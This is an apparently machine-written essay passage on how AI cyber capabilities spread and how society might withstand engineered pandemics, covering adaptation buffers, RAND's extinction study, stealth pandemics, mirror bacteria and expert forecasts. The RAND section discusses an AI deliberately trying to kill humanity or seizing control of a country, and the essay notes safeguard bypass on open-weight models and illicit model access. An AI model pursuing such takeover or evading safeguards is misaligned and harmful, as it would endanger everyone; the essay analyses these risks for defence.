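Whether more people can attack on this scale depends partly on how AI capabilities spread. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them becomes harder as more developers catch up. They therefore recommend more effort on adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent.

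"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" distinguishes between avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them, and remedying the damage afterwards. For a campaign like the one against PaperCut, avoidance could mean prosecuting operators or taking vulnerable servers off the public internet. Defence would include patches and stronger logins. Remedy would include restoring a school's records from a backup. Remedies can help even when an attack is too fast to stop, as long as the attacker can't reach the backups too.

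Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the time available for such preparations an "adaptation buffer" in the essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer begins when the most advanced AI systems first show a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Toner expects the cost of reproducing any capability to fall quickly, so society can't count on keeping it scarce. But because the capability appears in the leading models first, defenders have a chance to prepare before most attackers get it.

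Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Epoch AI and July AISI estimates overlap, so they don't show whether the gap changed between July and October. Once a model is available for download, its developer can no longer control who uses it, and users can easily bypass its safeguards, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out.

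OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind, one could match its performance on Zero Energy in May or June 2027, or somewhat earlier, since the older GPT-6 Astra also solved the test. Some attackers may not have to wait that long. The NCSC reports that attackers already buy illegal access to closed models from resellers, although the developer still has some chance to detect and block their misuse.

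Restricting access to the newest models for six months can prevent harm if hospitals use the time to protect themselves, even though the capability spreads in the end. If nobody uses the time, the restriction only postpones the same attacks. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was no longer possible to keep strong offensive capabilities out of the wrong hands. That may be true over a year or two, but it doesn't make a shorter delay pointless.

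Slammer's victims had about six months to install a single patch, roughly as long as the present buffer, and at least 75,000 machines still lacked it. Organisations now have hundreds of patches to install and must also prepare for attacks they haven't seen. Six months is enough for a company to require stronger logins, remove servers that don't need to be on the public internet, install critical updates automatically and practise working without its computers. It is probably too short for a hospital to replace scanners that run on outdated software, or for a power company to redesign its control systems. Software makers could use the time to shorten the delay that Epoch AI found between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

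The buffers for different capabilities also overlap. In April 2026, the best closed model took over a small, weakly defended network. By Epoch AI's estimate, downloadable models should have been able to do the same by October or November, but by then closed models could already take over a hardened network. A company that uses each buffer to prepare only for the latest test result will always be behind, so it makes sense to start with measures that don't depend on how good the attacker is, such as offline backups.

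## Engineered pathogens: scenario studies and expert forecasts

Nobody has observed an engineered pandemic, so the evidence consists of scenarios and expert judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with computer attacks, where researchers can correct their estimates using breach reports and counts of known flaws. Biological attacks have been very rare and very different from one another, so risk models for them rest on what experts already believe and cannot be tested against outcomes.

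Scenarios can still test the claim that society would stop an engineered pandemic. For a given scenario, we can ask which of the four brakes would stop the pandemic and whether that brake would work in time.

### RAND's search for a path to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and did not count the collapse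 of civilisation as success.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but not nuclear war, because some people would probably survive even if every warhead in the world exploded. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's population of about 8.2 billion would leave more than 800,000 people alive. A few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

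However, the team thought that lethality of nearly 100% was probably possible. The main obstacle would then be reaching the communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. RAND's case for survival therefore depends heavily on people noticing the danger and changing their behaviour before they are infected. An AI would also have to keep running after the people who maintain its power supply and computers had died.

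The RAND team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They also warned that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that a very advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND's researchers had thought of. It also argued that an attacker can take control of a country without killing most of its people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI in control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

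A reader defended RAND, fairly pointing out that the study had deliberately examined only methods of killing everyone and that the critics had not offered a concrete alternative. The Dutch example shows that organised resistance can end after few deaths, but the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded. Surrender cannot end an epidemic, so the example is little help in predicting how a society would respond to one.

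### Why survival is a weak limit

Humanity survives in every row of this table, but showing that some people would survive is much easier than showing that the damage would be limited.

| Share of people killed | Deaths worldwide | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a country of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in the Black Death | 2.9 billion | 5.3 billion | 6.5 million |
| 90% | 7.4 billion | 820 million | 1 million |
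| 99% | 8.1 billion | 82 million | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 8.2 billion | 820,000 | 1,000 |

A pandemic that killed 90% of people would still cause more than fifty times as many deaths as the Black Death. A limit just short of extinction therefore changes the tail of the death-toll distribution about as little as Cirillo and Taleb's ceiling at the world population, which had almost no effect on their tail exponent.

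The survivors' location also matters. If 800,000 people live together on remote islands, they may be able to farm and raise children. If the same number survive because they happen to be resistant, a town of 10,000 will have one survivor on average, who may have no way of finding the others.

### Fast pandemics and hidden ones

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of pandemic that could bring down a society. A "Wildfire" pandemic is fast, obvious and very deadly. A "Stealth" pandemic also spreads fast, but it causes few symptoms until years after infection, when most people already have the disease. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the paper, is the best-known advocate of the distinction.

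A Wildfire pandemic would frighten nearly everyone into staying at home. But contact between people could only fall so far, because the workers who provide food, water, electricity and policing have to keep meeting others. If too many of those workers die or refuse to work, households run out of supplies and people have to go out to search for them, which spreads the disease and further disrupts the remaining services.

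Fear can add to the damage. Gopal and colleagues argue that essential workers might stay at home even while cases were falling if they believed they would carry a deadly virus back to their families. They estimate that losing the workers who make and distribute fertiliser would by itself cause three billion people to starve. Indirect deaths could then outnumber deaths from the infection.

We don't know how many workers would refuse to work. Most carried on during Covid-19, and many caught the virus, but their risk of death was much smaller. Workers who stay at home run out of food, which gives them a reason to go back, and governments could use soldiers for some of the work. Even if nobody refuses to work, a society can lose basic services because too many people fall ill at once, as happened in Mexico in 1520.

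In *Kevin Esvelt on cults that want to kill everyone*, Esvelt asks listeners to picture the Stealth pandemic as a "fast-spreading respiratory HIV". This is almost the same virus that Scott Sumner accepted as an exception to the claim about deadlier diseases. Such a virus also undermines RAND's argument about isolated communities, because people would have no reason to isolate themselves until it was too late, and only communities that were already cut off would be safe.

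| Brake | Fast, obvious pandemic | Hidden pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | Strong, but essential work has to continue | Begins after most people are infected |
| Emergency mobilisation | Begins at once, but a vaccine may come too late | Begins late, though researchers may find a treatment before most patients fall ill |
| Quarantine | Protects places that close their borders in time | Nobody knows there is anyone to isolate |
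| Running out of susceptibles | Stops the spread after a huge number of deaths | Stops the spread, but infected people will still fall ill |

Mobilisation is the only response with a better chance against the hidden disease once people know about it. If an early-warning system finds the virus soon after it appears, Gopal and colleagues expect scientists to have at least a year before the first patients fall ill. HIV drugs show that treatment can keep infected people alive without a cure, but they took many years to develop, so a year might not be enough.

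### Many outbreaks at once

Gopal and colleagues also consider a deliberate attack that starts outbreaks in many places at once. Natural pandemics usually begin in one place, which gives the rest of the world some warning.

Starting an epidemic with more infected people raises the total number of infections less than it may seem. An epidemic that starts with 64 infected people instead of one is six doublings ahead, which is 18 days if infections double every three days. Starting in many countries at once has a much larger effect on containment. Suppose each country independently has a 90% chance of stopping an outbreak on its territory. If the disease arrives in one country, it has a 10% chance of escaping. If it arrives in 20 countries at once, the chance that at least one of them fails to stop it is 88%. Even if each country succeeds 99% of the time, that chance is 18%.

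In reality the chances aren't independent. Countries can share tests and advice, which helps all of them, but they can also run out of the same supplies at once. Help from abroad would be scarcer too. Other countries could send help to West Africa in 2014 because they had no large Ebola outbreak of their own.

Simultaneous outbreaks also leave cities less time to learn from one another. In 1918 and 2020, many American cities had some warning from places the disease reached earlier. If every city had its first deaths in the same week, each would have to discover the danger for itself.

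Several different diseases at once would be even harder to respond to. Immunity to one would not protect people against the others, and laboratories would have to develop a test and a vaccine for each. Avoiding contact and breathing clean air would lose less of their effectiveness, because they make people safer from every respiratory disease. A country that closes its borders before any of the diseases arrive would also be protected against all of them, as American Samoa was against influenza in 1918.

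### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria, if created, might keep spreading even after they ran out of people to infect. Proteins and DNA have a "handedness", like a left or right glove, and all known life uses the same versions. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. Nobody has made one, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) thought in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away.

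Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues feared it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, so it could persist in soil and water. The researchers stressed that their analysis was uncertain, and most had initially doubted that the risk was serious.

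The reproduction number would be a poor measure of the threat from a disease caused by mirror bacteria, because people could catch it from their surroundings. Suppose everyone has a 5% chance each year of a lethal infection from soil, plants or animals. After 30 years, 79% would have caught it, even if no patient infected anyone else. Isolating patients would hardly help. Survivors might not become immune, and the bacteria could live on without human hosts. People could protect themselves with filtered air and treated water, but they could not put every crop and wild animal indoors. Adamala and colleagues concluded that mirror antibiotics and resistant crops were very unlikely to be enough, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems.

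A later modelling study suggests that the danger may be much smaller. Mirror microbes would struggle to digest most natural food, and Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports that ordinary microbes would outcompete them in the wild. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* reports that critics are still worried because the harm could be extreme if the model is wrong. Adamala and colleagues had also argued that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough in many environments for mirror bacteria to grow, so the dispute is partly about whether those nutrients would be enough for them to compete with ordinary microbes. If the modelling study is right, a shortage of food would limit the damage without any human response.

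Scientists also disagree about how urgent the problem is. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, though that ability can grow and still be far from producing an organism.

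Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria. Such a ban would not depend on any of the four brakes, but it would have to hold everywhere, because a single failure could be irreversible.

### Preparing the response in advance

Many of these problems arise because people respond too late or can't avoid contact. Gopal and colleagues think most of the technology for a reliable defence already exists. Their paper and the Four Pillars proposal of 2025 recommend much the same measures: better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, early detection and faster medical countermeasures.

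Protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure during unavoidable contact. According to Gopal and colleagues, N95 masks block 79% to 90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57% to 86% when worn loosely. Even with a mask, the risk adds up over many working days. Suppose an unprotected worker has a 5% chance of infection on each shift, and the risk falls in proportion to the particles inhaled. The table shows the risk over 100 shifts.

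| Protection | Share of particles blocked | Chance of infection over 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99% |
| Mask, worn loosely | 70% | 78% |
| Mask, worn well | 90% | 39% |
| Hood or helmet supplied with filtered air | 99.97% | 0.15% |

The last figure is the standard that Gopal and colleagues propose for essential workers. It leaves out infections at home or during meals, which could become the main risk. Devices that pump filtered air around the face exist, but they are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. Gopal and colleagues want a version that costs about $200 a year. If a tenth of a country's ten million people needed one, the total would be $200 million a year, or $20 per inhabitant. Workers would also have to trust the equipment enough to keep going to work.

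Cleaner indoor air reduces infections without requiring people to change their behavior. Suppose that half of transmission happens in public buildings, and that ventilation and germicidal lamps prevent 80% of that transmission. R would then fall by 40%, for example from 3 to 1.8. This would slow the epidemic but not stop it, and other precautions would need to prevent less transmission to end it. Cleaner air would also reduce infections before anyone discovered the disease, and among people who didn't believe it was dangerous.

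Early detection matters most for hidden diseases. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage from airports and cities and look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common. They don't need to know what the sequence does, because anything that causes a pandemic has to become more common as it spreads. If infections double every five days, detecting the disease when one person in 1,000 is infected leaves about 45 days before half the population has caught it, and detecting it at one in 100,000 leaves about 78 days.

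But governments would have to use those days. Gopal and colleagues doubt that politicians would order costly restrictions when nobody was ill and the predicted deaths were years away. Britain delayed in March 2020 even though people were already dying in Italy. Gopal and colleagues therefore propose recruiting trusted scientists and doctors in advance to examine infected people and warn the public. This might help, but such a warning would test public trust much more than Covid-19 did.

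Vaccines have been too slow to stop a virus that spreads very fast. Gopal and colleagues count 586 days from the sequencing of the Covid-19 virus until a billion people had received a vaccine. The Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, is an international goal to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The American government's goal is to make one widely available in the United States within 130 days. Even if these goals were met, a vaccine against a virus as fast as Omicron would come too late for many people unless something else slowed the spread.

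To estimate how much the spread of a new virus would have to slow, even with a faster vaccine, suppose that 1,000 people are infected when scientists identify it and that the aim is to keep total infections below ten million until vaccination ends the epidemic. Infections can then double about 13 times. If each case infects others after five days and R would be 3.2 without a response, the requirements are as follows.

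| Time until vaccination ends the epidemic | Shortest acceptable doubling time | Highest acceptable R | Required cut in transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 7.5 days | 1.6 | 50% |
| 130 days | 10 days | 1.4 | 55% |
| 586 days | 44 days | 1.1 | 66% |

The required cut in transmission is fairly similar across the rows, but people have to sustain it for three months in the first and more than a year and a half in the last. A faster vaccine therefore mainly shortens the period in which fatigue, poverty or a shortage of workers can make the response fail. The first row is optimistic because the 100 Days Mission's target covers only the time until a vaccine is ready, and people still have to receive it.

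In August 2026 Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and Michael McQuade proposed a broader American plan in the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*. It includes a nationwide monitoring system with legal deadlines for detection, an emergency fund that pays out automatically, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government can call on in a crisis. The reserve is modelled on the government's arrangement for using airlines' planes. These measures would shorten the response delay by settling funding and authority beforehand.

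Sherwood-Randall and McQuade also hope that attackers who expect to fail will be less likely to try. A vaccine stockpile against one disease may instead lead an attacker to choose another, as in the National Academies' model of attackers who watch the defence. Clean air and good respirators are harder to get around because they protect against any airborne pathogen. But defences do little to deter someone who doubts that they work, and none of these measures helps unless governments pay for it in advance.

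AI could speed up parts of the response. It will probably help detect an attack, trace its source and develop treatments quickly, according to a workshop report from CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

### How much AI has helped beginners so far

Some evidence suggests that AI has added little to the danger so far, at least for people without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 77 novices could use AI models for laboratory work and 76 others could use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the main set of tasks.

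With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate with AI that is about a quarter of the rate without it to one that is 2.6 times as high. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

AI helped beginners much more on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible because answering questions about biology is different from doing lab work. If practical skill is the main obstacle, test scores will overstate the danger until AI can teach that skill or robots can replace it.

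Specialised tools for designing biological molecules are also improving, but NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes recent progress as continued refinement. According to War on the Rocks, such tools could not yet create from scratch a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. All of this evidence concerns how likely an attack is, not how well society would respond to one.

### What forecasters expect

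For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. WISH Pittsburgh reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

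In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over 25 years, a constant annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 7%, and one of 1.5% to about 31%.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, two months after the survey closed. This doesn't necessarily make 1.5% the right estimate, because the experts may have overestimated what a high score on the test would mean in practice, as the trial with novices suggests. Their error about the timing is also a reason to treat their other estimates with caution.

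The survey also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a demanding piece of laboratory work, the median expert expected a yearly risk of 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their best models closed and protected them against misuse, and if the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI. They would help less if models that anyone can download soon caught up, because keeping the best models closed would then only give society time to adapt. The safeguards make attacks less likely but don't limit an epidemic that has already begun.

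We can't work out how heavy the tail is from a forecast for epidemics above a single size. This matters because expected deaths depend on the tail. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

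That average depends heavily on how many people the largest epidemics kill. Suppose each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people and the tail exponent is 0.62, as in Cirillo and Taleb's fit. If society's response limits every epidemic to ten million deaths, the average is also about 1.4 million. If only the size of the world population limits deaths, the average is about 19 million. In this example, limiting the tail therefore changes expected deaths by more than the increase that GovAI attributes to AI.

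An earlier tournament shows how much informed people disagree about this. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, it took place from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Both groups considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses their answers to calculate yearly risks:

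| Group | Engineered pandemic in a given year | Extinction if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Experts on the subject | 0.58% | 3.9% |

The experts thought an engineered pandemic about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did, and they thought such a pandemic about twenty times as likely to end in extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. So the groups disagreed more about how severe a pandemic would be than about whether one would happen. The calculation depends on assumptions about when such pandemics become possible, and both groups were forecasting an unprecedented event.

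The Forecasting Research Institute ran a newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), in May and June 2026, but it covered AI catastrophes in general. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

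Taken at face value, these answers imply a tail exponent of only about 0.2 to 0.3, a heavier tail than in any of the fits to past epidemics. An event ten times as large would be at least half as likely. The comparison is rough because the questions used different conditions and people find it hard to judge very small probabilities. But the experts apparently did not expect society's response to make the largest events much rarer than smaller ones.

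In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed about whether society's response would limit the damage. Some expected governments to impose protective rules in response to smaller disasters, before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.
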